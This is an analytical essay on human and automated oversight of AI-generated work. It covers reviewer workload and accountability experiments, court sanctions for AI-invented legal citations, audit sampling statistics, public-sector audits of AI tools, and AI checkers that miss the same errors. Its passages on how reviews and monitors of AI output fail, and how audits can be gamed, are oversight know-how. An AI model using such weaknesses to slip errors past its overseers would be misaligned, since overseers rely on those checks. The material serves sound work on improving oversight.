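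An organisation that sets a limit also needs a rule for work that exceeds it. He and his colleagues advise software companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to monitor which code people no longer read.

Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct, and be motivated to do the job properly. Extra reading time helps reviewers recognise problems and perhaps control their own conduct, but it does not give them the power to block AI work that contains an error.

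Giving reviewers the authority to reject work may not be enough if rejecting it counts against a colleague or takes much longer than approving it. At the software company, every rejected change lowered a colleague's count of merged pull requests. Reviewers could still withhold approval, and the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, so the target did not make approval automatic. In the office, rejecting a draft would take little longer than approving it if the reviewer could send it to a colleague with a one-line reason instead of rewriting it himself. The office would then need to check a sample of the rejections too, because a reviewer who can easily pass on work may return correct drafts.

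## Whether personal accountability makes people check more carefully

A reviewer who has enough time and the authority to stop a bad draft may still approve it unread. His organisation can make him accountable by putting his name on the decision, asking him to justify it and penalising him if he can't. The duty account supports this because a signatory vouches for the work. That reason doesn't depend on whether accountability makes people check more, which researchers have tested in experiments.

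### Four posts for a clothing shop

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) report six experiments with 1,370 participants in all. In the first, about 200 people played employees of a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. They could check the posts against the shop's details. Two posts were correct. One of the others said the shop was open around the clock, although it closed every evening, and the other offered free shipping on all orders, although only orders over $50 qualified.

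Le and Kunz told one group to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager for review. They told the other group that basic verification was enough and that no manager would review the posts before they went to the client.

Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and higher scorers were more likely to accept the incorrect posts. Each extra point on the measure raised the odds of accepting the incorrect post about opening hours by about 75%, and the one about shipping by about 60%. Complacency made no clear difference to whether participants accepted the two correct posts. The pattern was similar in an experiment with 160 retail workers, in which an AI summary of customer reviews praised a choice of colours that no customer had mentioned. Workers with more years in retail were not clearly less complacent.

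However, the main analyses compare participants by how accountable they felt, not by the group they were randomly assigned to. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them probably comes from the instructions. A difference between people who felt more and less accountable could instead come from personality, since a conscientious person may feel accountable and check carefully whatever the instructions are.

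The instructions did change how accountable people felt, but in the first experiment the average ratings differed by less than half a point (6.07 versus 5.63). If the estimates are right and the links are causal, a drop in felt accountability of that size would increase complacency enough to raise the odds of accepting the opening-hours post by about 7%. If 50% of participants would otherwise have accepted it, about 52% would now do so. Apart from this effect through complacency, feeling less accountable had no clear effect on accepting either wrong post.

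The two sets of instructions also differed in several ways. People in the second group who checked less were partly following their instructions. The manager's review could have made the first group more careful, because their mistakes would be seen, or less careful, because they could rely on the manager to catch them. An organisation that copied the stricter arrangement would need managers with time to review the work.

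### Feeling accountable

Psychologists studied accountability as a remedy for automation bias long before generative AI. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested it on two groups of people and described their results in terms of who saw themselves as accountable. In a thesis that reviews research on accountability, Wilkins cites a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

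A study of pilots had less encouraging results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into mistakes. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Differences appeared only when the researchers regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

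Pilots may already feel so responsible for an aircraft that an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. An experimenter may have more effect on office workers who expect nobody to review their decisions. But the pilots' results, like Le and Kunz's, do not show whether feeling accountable makes people careful or whether careful people tend to feel accountable. An organisation can also put a name on every decision without making anyone feel accountable.

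### Workload, shared tasks and results

In another of Le and Kunz's experiments, about 280 participants handled a refund request using an AI report that failed to mention a missing charger. Some participants read a detailed procedure and others a simple one, and some read that they had several other urgent tasks. Those who felt less accountable were clearly more complacent only when the procedure was detailed and the workload was also heavy. Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is most harmful under pressure.

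Participants read about the pressure in a story but had no real competing tasks or time limit, so those who felt accountable could always take a few more minutes. The result may help an employer whose staff have time to check but are tempted to do something else, though it can't show that accountability helps a reviewer who has five minutes for a twelve-minute check.

Sharing a task can also weaken checking. In an experiment about scheduling appointments at a clinic, the AI overlooked a doctor's request for a break. Among participants told that their work was closely tied to their colleagues', the more complacent ones were less willing to check AI output, but complacency made no clear difference among those told that they worked independently.

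Le and Kunz attribute their result to people in a team assuming that somebody else will monitor quality. But they also told the independent workers that errors would have little impact and the team members that errors could disrupt everyone's work, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of sharing. If the explanation is right, two reviewers who share a draft should each know which part they are checking. In the invented office, for example, one could check the household's income and the other its size.

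In the last experiment, Le and Kunz told some participants that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedures, and others that it would judge them on results such as customer satisfaction. An AI-written letter rejected a customer's warranty claim by blaming the power supply in his home, although a diagnostic report suggested that his television might be defective. Among participants judged on procedure, the more complacent had a stronger tendency to accept false output, but there was no such link among those judged on results.

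This may be because people can follow every step of a procedure without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs. But at an average level of complacency, neither group was clearly more likely to accept errors. Accountability for results seems to have protected against complacency without making the group as a whole more careful.

It is also difficult to judge a reviewer on results that nobody knows. Claimants appeal against refusals but seldom complain about being overpaid, so a reviewer whose bonus depended on having few complaints could earn it by approving doubtful claims. The office would do better to judge him on how many planted errors he catches.

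### What courts require of lawyers

Le and Kunz's participants were playing a role and faced little consequence for accepting a false post, but lawyers who file AI-invented citations face real penalties. The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, lawyers for a man who had applied to the council as homeless cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on his own client's legal research, as Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* explains. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator but did not start contempt proceedings.

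The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* quotes the ruling at length.

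The judges also said that people who run legal practices, such as managing partners and heads of chambers (groups of barristers who share offices and staff), must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands and meets their obligations. Guidance alone is not enough, and at future hearings about lawyers' misuse of AI, the court may ask what their leaders did to prevent it. The law firm CMS lists the available sanctions, which range from public admonition to contempt proceedings and, in extreme cases, referral to the police. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is Your Firm or Chambers Ready?* warns that supervisors could now face consequences too.

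The ruling therefore combines the duty account with the control account, holding both the lawyer and the firm responsible. A junior lawyer is still accountable for a fake citation even if his firm never trained him, and the firm has to do more than dismiss him.

American courts have punished individuals severely. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one defence brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a later brief. In February 2026, Judge Failla found he had acted in bad faith, because he either knew his citations were unsound or consciously avoided finding out. She entered judgment against his client, who may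 have suffered the heavier penalty, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

A lawyer who does not know how often AI is wrong has less reason to check it. In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held Stephen Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000 over a murder appeal brief that contained invented witnesses and police testimony. Khaleej Times' *Lawyer fined $5,000 after filing ChatGPT-made fake testimony in murder case* (2026) reports that Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood how much ChatGPT could make up. The justices, one of whom asked him whether he watched the news, found that hard to believe.

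When deciding penalties, courts sometimes consider what a lawyer could have done. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

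### A rising number of cases

Mata v. Avianca, in 2023, was the first prominent case of lawyers using AI-invented material. It involved ten fabricated decisions, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material. The software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but he later called that expectation naive (Willison, 2025).

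Willison found 116 cases in the database in late May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports about 712 by the end of December, some 90% of them from that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) lists 1,545 for early June 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a vendor that analysed the database, gives 2,184 for 10 October. The database therefore grew by just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026.

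The running total of court cases involving fake citations is weak evidence that sanctions do not work, because the total can only rise, and even a faster pace may reflect wider use of AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and courts catch 100 with fake citations. If they file 40,000 the next year and courts catch 200, the number caught has doubled while the rate has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. Nobody counts AI-assisted briefs, so the real rate is unknown.

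Judges and opposing lawyers have probably become better at spotting fakes as well, and Charlotin now offers an automated citation checker. His database covers only decisions in which a court dealt with AI-invented material and, as he is quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, does not track all fake citations. More checking by judges would add cases to it even if lawyers had become more careful. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, so a penalty announced in the summer cannot have deterred a brief filed that spring.

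Some of the people in the database represent themselves and have no law licence to lose. An analysis published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society excluded them to focus on lawyers.

None of this shows that sanctions make people check more carefully. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a party's filings contained fabricated citations even after the court had fined the party and its lawyer and restricted further motions. The earlier penalties were mainly for other misconduct, but they should have made everyone involved more careful. A better test would check the citations in random samples of briefs filed before and after a court introduces a new rule. One rule that could be tested this way is a change to one US state's court rules, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), that requires filers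 to verify that their authorities exist.

### What skipping a check costs the worker

A paralegal in an invented law firm sends clients AI-written letters, which take ten minutes each to check. Suppose 2% of the letters contain a serious error, the firm traces 10% of those errors back to him, and each traced error costs him a penalty as unpleasant as 40 hours of extra work. If he skips a check, his expected penalty is

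0.02 × 0.10 × 40 hours = 0.08 hours, or 4.8 minutes.

Skipping the check saves the paralegal ten minutes and loses him an expected 4.8, so a purely self-interested paralegal would not check. If the firm traced half of the errors, he would lose an expected 24 minutes by skipping and would be better off checking. The break-even point is a tracing rate of about 21%.

The firm could instead leave tracing at 10% and raise the penalty to more than 83 hours. In theory this has the same effect, but a rare and severe penalty works only if the paralegal believes in it, and he may never have seen anyone receive it.

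If each error causes the paralegal's client 40 hours of trouble, an unchecked letter causes an average of 48 minutes of trouble, nearly five times as long as the check takes. The paralegal bears only a tenth of that, so skipping the check makes sense for him, but he is over-relying on the AI by the definition used here.

A more accurate AI system weakens the checker's incentive to check. If the error rate falls to 1%, the firm has to trace about 42% of errors to make checking worthwhile for him. The same share is needed if the error rate stays at 2% but he catches only half of the errors when he checks, because checking then prevents only half as many penalties. The threat of a penalty is therefore least effective on people who don't know enough to check well.

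People also have to know roughly how often the AI is wrong. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 finding that legal research systems that draw on a database of real documents still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. If 17% of letters had errors, the paralegal would lose nearly 41 minutes on average by skipping a check, even if only 10% of errors were traced to him. But if he believed the error rate was 1%, he would expect to lose only 2.4 minutes. He might change his behaviour more if he were told the true rate than if the penalty were doubled.

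Few people calculate like this, and many would check the work because they take pride in it or care about the client. The calculation is more useful for showing which changes would make people check more carefully. An organisation that rarely traces errors shouldn't expect much from a policy that says staff are "fully accountable".

### When there is no time to check

The calculation assumes that the paralegal has ten minutes to spend. In the invented public office, a reviewer receives 100 drafts a day but has time to read only 40 properly. The 60 he leaves unread contain an average of 1.2 errors in total. If the office traces half of those errors and applies the same 40-hour penalty to each, he can expect 24 hours of penalties for every eight-hour day.

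Doubling the penalty would make that 48 hours, but he could still read only 40 of the 100 drafts. He might work unpaid evenings for a while, hurry through all 100, return the unread drafts or look for another job. He might also choose to read the refusals first, because claimants appeal against those. That would help claimants, but only because wrongful refusals are both the errors most likely to be traced to him and the ones that hurt claimants most.

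The same penalty has a different effect if it falls on the office's budget. The head of the office sends out 600 decisions a day unread, and about 12 of them are wrong. If half of these errors were traced, the penalties would cost his budget the equivalent of 240 hours of work a day. Fifteen more reviewers could read all 600 decisions in a combined 120 hours a day, so hiring them would save money. If only 10% of the errors were traced, the penalties would come to 48 hours and it would be cheaper to keep sending the decisions out unread, so holding the head accountable leads to more checking only if enough errors are traced.

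Many workplaces have not decided who is accountable. In a survey of 514 US workers by TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who answers for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* that 74% of company leaders said AI-drafted documents got an independent review, compared with 23% of safety professionals. Leaders who believe these documents are already reviewed have little reason to provide time for it.

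TRADESAFE also gave respondents a scenario in which a mistake in a safety procedure led to a serious injury. When AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56% blamed company leadership or the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. When somebody had reviewed the draft, the share blaming leadership or the safety department fell to 39%. Adding a reviewer seems to protect leaders from blame whether or not the reviewer had time to read the document, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would suggest. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in employers' worries, and an opinion survey can't show who was at fault, but this comparison is more informative than the rest of the survey because the scenario was randomised.

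### Owning up to mistakes

Penalties can also discourage people from reporting errors. Suppose the paralegal notices a serious mistake in a letter he sent last week. If he reports it, he is certain to face the 40-hour penalty. If he keeps quiet, he has a 10% chance of being found out, so his expected penalty is four hours, 36 fewer than if he reports it.

Doubling the penalty widens that gap to 72 hours. Raising the tracing rate to 50% narrows it to 20 hours, because staying silent is then riskier. Better tracing therefore makes people more willing to check and to report, while a harsher penalty encourages them to check but also to hide what they find later.

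Some evidence suggests that people hide things when they fear blame, as some Linux contributors did with their use of AI. But little of this evidence directly concerns errors in AI work. The paralegal's calculation shows why staying silent would be rational, but not how common it is.

Silence is harmful because a single report can reveal many errors. Suppose a reviewer notices that the AI misreads overtime, but he has already approved one draft with that error. If he fears being punished for it, he may not report the problem, and the office may lose its chance to correct the other drafts.

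Supporters of just culture, which Reason recommended, reply that an organisation can punish only recklessness. A reviewer who read the payslip but misunderstood it could then report his mistake safely.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which the paper associates with negligence, people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence they could easily have found. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A reviewer who saw the payslip and still approved the refusal has more to explain than one who never opened the file, unless he had reason to think the payslip was out of date. But if an office punished only those who had seen contrary evidence, its staff would be safer not looking. Judge Failla avoided that problem by treating a lawyer who consciously avoided learning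 the truth like one who knew it.

What counts as an honest error also changes over time. A lawyer who trusted ChatGPT's citations in early 2023 could plausibly say that he had never heard of the problem. By September 2026, Aarons could not persuade New Mexico's justices of that. An organisation has to tell its staff what it now expects them to know, or it will punish some of them for not knowing about problems that were only reported in the news.

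The paralegal also has to decide whether to report a mistake before he knows how his manager will classify it. If she might call it reckless, he may stay quiet even if the firm promises to forgive honest errors. The firm can reduce that risk by promising not to penalise anyone who promptly reports an error in work they checked. It could also reduce the penalty for people who report errors in work they didn't check. At a 10% tracing rate, the reduced penalty would have to be under four hours to make reporting worthwhile.

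Such leniency should not weaken the incentive to check by much, because a paralegal who never looks at his letters will rarely find their errors before somebody else does. The firm would still need a way to find the errors that nobody reports, and threatening individuals cannot provide one.

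## What auditing a sample can establish

To find the errors nobody reports, an organisation has to look for them. The invented office sends out about 20,000 decisions in a month of 20 working days. An auditor could draw 300 of them at random and work out each claim again from the claimant's documents. At twelve minutes each, this would take her 60 hours, compared with 4,000 hours to examine all 20,000.

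She could use her results to estimate how many decisions are wrong, but she would have to test separately whether the reviewers had done what the office promised. If the AI made few errors that month, most decisions would be right even if no reviewer had opened a file. Similarly, under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for audits of financial controls, a company's controls can have a serious weakness even if its accounts contain no serious error.

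### Finding no errors in 300 decisions

If a share p of the office's decisions is wrong, each randomly chosen decision has a 1 − p chance of being right. The chance that all n decisions in a sample are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing an error, and a sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance.

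Suppose an auditor checks 300 decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be only 4.9% (0.99^300), and at any higher rate it would be smaller. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

The shortcut 3/n gives nearly the same answer. It is roughly the value of p that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 5%, and for 300 decisions it is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. After 60 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only risks above about 5%.

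The total number of decisions hardly affects what a random sample can establish. A sample of 300 supports almost the same conclusion about 20,000 decisions as about two million, so an office whose AI triples its output does not need to triple its audit sample.

The auditor may also miss errors. If a share p of decisions contain errors and she notices only 80% of them, her chance of finding an error in any one decision is 0.8p. A sample of 300 in which she finds no errors then shows that 0.8p is below 1%, so p is below 1.25%. If she notices half, the limit is 2%. These limits assume that she misses errors at random. If the AI sometimes leaves a claimant's second child out of the calculation and she never checks for that, she will miss every such error however many decisions she examines.

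Most audits of the office would find at least one wrong decision. If the auditor finds that 6 of the 300 decisions are wrong, her best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%. If she finds nine wrong decisions the next month, the office has little reason to conclude that its AI has got worse.

The upper limit from a sample with no errors is also a poor figure to use in planning. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be cautious may backfire in later calculations. For example, if one AI system made no errors in 300 decisions and another made none in 100, their upper limits are 1% and 3%. An office that bought the first system because of its lower limit would be choosing the system with the longer test, which may not be more accurate.

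Sampling is worst for finding rare disasters. If the AI makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. The office makes 10,000 decisions every ten working days, so it would make this mistake about 25 times a year. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditor would need to check 30,000 decisions, which would take all ten reviewers 75 days. The office would do better to think of the worst mistakes in advance and, where software can recognise them, use it to search every decision.

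### Which decisions to draw

If 30% of the office's decisions are refusals, a random sample of 300 will contain about 90. The auditor may want more, because wrong refusals do the most harm. She can draw a stratified sample by dividing the decisions into groups and sampling each group at random.

Say she takes 200 refusals and 100 approvals, and finds that eight of the refusals and one of the approvals are wrong. Nine errors in 300 looks like a rate of 3%, but she has deliberately taken too many refusals. To estimate the overall rate, she has to weight each group by its share of the office's decisions:

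0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%.

The figure for approvals depends on a single error, so it is very rough.

She could instead pick the decisions that look most likely to be wrong, such as those based on handwritten payslips. If she checks 100 of these and finds 12 errors, the office can correct 12 decisions, more than it could expect from 100 random ones. But she can't conclude that 12% of all decisions are wrong, or estimate the rate among the rest, because she has not looked at any of them. An auditor who wants both to find errors and to estimate their frequency needs a random sample as well.

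The same gap exists in Queensland, Australia, where AI examines traffic camera photographs for drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seat belts. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and flagged 2.7 million for staff at the company that runs the system. Those staff passed 137,000 to the state's revenue office, where two people review each case, and 114,000 fines followed.

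Staff at the company therefore stopped about 95% of what the AI had flagged, which protected many drivers from wrongful fines. The staff can't tell from this work how many offences the AI missed among the other 205.7 million assessments, because that would require checking a random sample of them. Not knowing may be acceptable for traffic fines, since a missed offence does the driver no injustice. But if a benefits office checked only the drafts its AI had marked as doubtful, the errors it missed would include wrongful refusals.

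### When the results go out of date

An audit describes the system and the cases that existed when the auditor drew her sample. If the provider then updates the model, the new version may make different errors, and a clean result for the old version does not establish an upper limit on the new one's error rate.

*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined two chat tools that VA clinicians use. Neither tool could search the web when the inspectors studied them, but by the time the review came out in June, the department had reported that one of them now could. The inspectors' remark that the tools' knowledge was out of date may no longer apply to that tool, and web search may have introduced errors that the inspectors could not have seen.

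The error rate can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the office's AI gets 1% of employees' claims wrong and 10% of self-employed people's. If self-employed people make 10% of claims, the overall error rate is 1.9%. If a recession raises their share to 30%, the overall error rate rises to 3.7%.

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they test a control in summer and must give an opinion on it at year-end. The PCAOB requires them to decide what further evidence they need for the months in between, taking account of any significant changes. The office could run each new version on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and switch only if the results are good enough. It also needs to keep drawing random samples, because tests on old claims would not protect it against a change in the claims. Checking fifteen decisions a day would take three hours and add up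 to 300 a month. If the provider updated the model every two weeks, the office would have only 150 decisions from each version, and even a sample with no errors would show only that the error rate was below about 2%.

### Testing the promise that a human reviews everything

Many organisations promise that a person will review all AI output. A legal commentary on the website Mondaq points out that this promise does not specify who reviews the output, what they see, how long they have and whether they can reject it without penalty. The commentary distinguishes the promise from the arrangements that carry it out, and both from the evidence that those arrangements worked. Auditors test the design, implementation and operating effectiveness of such a control.

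| What the auditor tests | Her question | Evidence she would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | If everyone followed the procedure, would it catch errors? | The written procedure, daily volumes, staff hours, reviewers' training, what the screen shows them |
| Implementation | Has the office really set it up? | System settings, a list of who can approve drafts, an attempt to send a test letter without approval |
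| Operating effectiveness | Did competent people carry it out throughout the period? | Approval times, documents opened, rejections and corrections, her own repeat of some reviews |

The invented office fails on design. The auditor can establish this without drawing a sample, because the office's reviewers have only 80 of the 200 hours they need each day. If the head of the office replies that his staff review each draft in under five minutes, she can ask for evidence that five minutes is enough.

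To test implementation, she can follow a single claim from its arrival to the final letter, using the same documents and software as the staff. She might find a button that approves fifty drafts at once. Queensland's transport department had access to a dashboard that showed how its staff used the state government's chat assistant. A list of the department's safeguards could have included the dashboard, but the Queensland Audit Office found that the department was not using it to monitor staff.

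The PCAOB ranks an auditor's methods for testing a control's operating effectiveness from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting records and repeating the control herself. Asking alone is not enough. Records are better, but a log showing that a payslip was open for four minutes does not prove that anyone read it. When the auditor repeats a review, she should decide the claim before she sees the reviewer's decision, or she may defer to him as he may have deferred to the AI. Even then, she learns little from the correct drafts, because a careless reviewer would also have approved them. A random sample of 300 will contain only about six wrong drafts, so planting errors is a quicker way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes.

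The 3/n rule also works for controls. If an auditor checks 60 random approvals and finds that the reviewer opened the payslip every time, she can be 95% confident that reviewers skip this step in fewer than about 5% of cases. Showing that a control is failing takes less evidence. If 20 of the 60 approvals took under ten seconds, she hardly needs to check more. A single lapse does not necessarily show that a control is ineffective, because the PCAOB accepts that an effective control may sometimes fail.

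### What auditors found in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the notes. The purchasing agency had given every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had assessed the notes. All 20 approved systems made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information, such as "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the tests.

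The agency approved them anyway, because accuracy made up only 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. A bidder could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

Two recordings can show that a system is unsafe, but they are far too few to show that it is safe. A system that made mistakes in 1% of its notes would have only a 2% chance of making a mistake in either of two recordings, so 20 failures out of 20 cannot plausibly be bad luck. Either such mistakes are common or the recordings were unusually difficult.

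Doctors were supposed to catch the errors. Guidelines told them to review the notes, but the systems did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditors recommended making suppliers add a compulsory confirmation. This would show who claimed to have checked each note, as the duty account requires, but a busy doctor could click the box without reading the note. The auditors worked from purchasing records and did not compare real patients' notes with what was said, so their findings do not show how many errors doctors catch.

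They had more direct evidence of what civil servants were doing, which they could not have got from reading the policy. The government had approved one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but monitoring data from April to August 2025 showed that it accounted for only 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites, and only 3% of staff had completed the optional training on responsible use.

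The auditors also criticised tests of a facial recognition system for checking people's identities online. The supplier had tried it on 214 people and said in its own report that this was too few. If 30 of them belonged to one ethnic group and the system recognised all 30, it could still fail for nearly 10% of people in that ethnic group. An auditor who wants to know how well the system works for each group therefore needs a large enough sample from each.

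### When nobody can list the AI's work

The VA's inspectors could not have drawn a random sample of AI-assisted medical records, because the department had no way to identify those records. The inspectors searched its safety-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none.

The 3/n rule would give a very low error rate here, but it applies only if someone would have noticed and recorded any errors. The reporting system had no category for AI. The person responsible for AI at the department's patient safety centre told inspectors that staff might classify a report by what happened to the patient, without mentioning the AI's role.

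An auditor with a complete list would still need to know what happened at each appointment, because nobody can find an omission by reading the note alone. In a study that the VA Office of Inspector General cites, AI-written notes left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

VA leaders had stressed that individual users were responsible for checking the tools' output. One said that official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". On the duty account, it may be fair to demand this of doctors. But the department had no way to find out whether doctors were checking the output, and on the control account the leaders were responsible for that. The department has since promised guidance and quality checks by April 2027.

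### Who does the audit

The manager who set the quota of 100 drafts a day should not choose which decisions the auditor sees or decide what counts as an error, because she has an interest in a good result, even if she is honest. The PCAOB requires auditors to be independent. When they rely on other people's tests, it also requires them to consider how competent and objective those people are. Auditors should not use the work of someone whose objectivity is low, however competent that person is.

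In Ontario, the suppliers produced their own test notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario objected that suppliers could have processed each recording several times. If a system produces an accurate note half the time, a supplier that runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one accurate note to submit. There is no evidence that any supplier did this. If some did, their systems are worse than the test suggested. The auditors recommended live demonstrations.

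Being independent does not give auditors more time, and they have begun to use AI themselves. The VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat, one of the two tools they were inspecting, to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They say they checked its output against the sources. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, requires a person to review AI-generated content before it informs an audit. Somebody outside the audit team would have to test these promises of human review, as they would any others.

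### Working for the auditor

Reviewers who know what the auditor counts can produce more of it without checking more carefully. If she counts written comments, they can type "checked" on every draft. If she looks at how long they kept the payslip open, they can leave it open without reading it. If she examines only refusals, they can take more care over refusals and rush the approvals. Reviewers can do this without bad faith, because those with too little time have to neglect something, and they take the least risk by neglecting work that nobody examines.

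She can make this harder by drawing her sample after the decisions have gone out, and by working out the claims again instead of counting signs of effort. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. The office should still tell reviewers what standard it expects, even if it does not say which files the auditor will open.

A small random audit does little to deter carelessness. If the auditor examines 15 of the day's 1,000 decisions, she has a 1.5% chance of picking any given error. With the 40-hour penalty from the paralegal's example and a 2% error rate, the audit adds about 43 seconds to the expected penalty for skipping a twelve-minute check. The office should therefore value the audit for what it reveals about the errors.

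### One careless reviewer or ten overloaded ones

The auditor's sample is too small to show reliably which reviewer is the least careful. Suppose each of the ten reviewers approved 30 of the 300 decisions in the sample, and all ten let through errors at a rate of 2%. There is still about a 72% chance that at least one of them will have two or more errors, while most of the others have one or none. That difference would be due to chance, so a manager would be wrong to discipline the reviewer for it.

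The same few errors can be better evidence of a shared cause. If five of the six wrong decisions involve overtime pay and come from four different reviewers, the AI probably misreads overtime, and the reviewers' screen may make the mistake hard to notice. The auditor can test this by giving all ten reviewers the same wrong draft. If nine approve it, replacing one of them will not help much.

To judge an individual fairly, she needs many more comparable cases. She could give every reviewer the same 50 planted errors over several months, with the same time for each draft. If nine reviewers each catch about 35 and the tenth catches 10, workload cannot explain the difference. He may be careless, or he may not know the rules. A record of the payslips he opened might help her tell which.

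Even if reviewers all approve drafts unopened for the same reason, that reason may not excuse them, because they may have had time to read every draft. The auditor therefore has to compare each reviewer's workload with their hours before treating an unread file as proof of carelessness.

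## Whether machines can do the checking

The auditor examines 300 of the 20,000 decisions the invented office sends out each month. Software could examine all 20,000 before they go out, the last as thoroughly as the first. Some organisations already check AI work this way, often with a second AI. A software company studied by He and colleagues did so when its output grew.

### What a pass establishes

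Some automated checks come close to guaranteeing a narrow point, while others offer little more than an opinion.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The theorem, as written in the checker's language, follows from its assumptions | The formal theorem may differ from what the author claims in words |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected result in every tested case | Untested cases, or a wrong expected result |
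| Comparison with source data | The figure matches the record | The record may be wrong, out of date or incomplete |
| Second AI model | The model reported no fault | Anything, at a rate that only testing can reveal |

A proof checker needs an argument with every step written out in a formal language such as Lean. It confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. If a theorem about every whole number passes this check, it holds even for numbers nobody has tried, whereas a test suite covers only the cases its authors thought of.

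The office could turn its payment rules into a program that recalculates the amount in every draft. The program would catch arithmetic errors but not a misread payslip, because it would start from the wrong income. Comparing that income with the employer's payroll return would catch the misreading, unless the return was out of date. Neither check would detect that a letter gave a confusing reason for the refusal. A second AI could look for that, but its approval would not guarantee that the reason was clear.

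The stricter checks require an exact definition of a correct answer. For a payment calculation, the law provides most of that definition. Nobody has exactly defined a clear letter or a good research idea, so people or an AI judge mostly check those.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose the office runs every draft past two AI checkers, and each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 20% of the errors the first lets through, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. That is an average of 0.8 of the day's 20 wrong drafts. If they miss the same errors, the second checker catches nothing the first missed, and 20% get past both, or four drafts a day.

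Most pairs will probably fall somewhere in between. The general rule is

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

If the second checker misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, together they miss 12% of all errors, or 2.4 drafts a day. If the checkers' misses were independent, adding a third would cut the share missed from 4% to 0.8%. But if they all missed the same errors, they would still miss 20%, however many checkers were added.

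Two AI models may have learned from much the same text, and both will struggle with the same blurred scan. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test all missed the same deleted passages, so an office might gain very little by adding another such reviewer to catch missing information.

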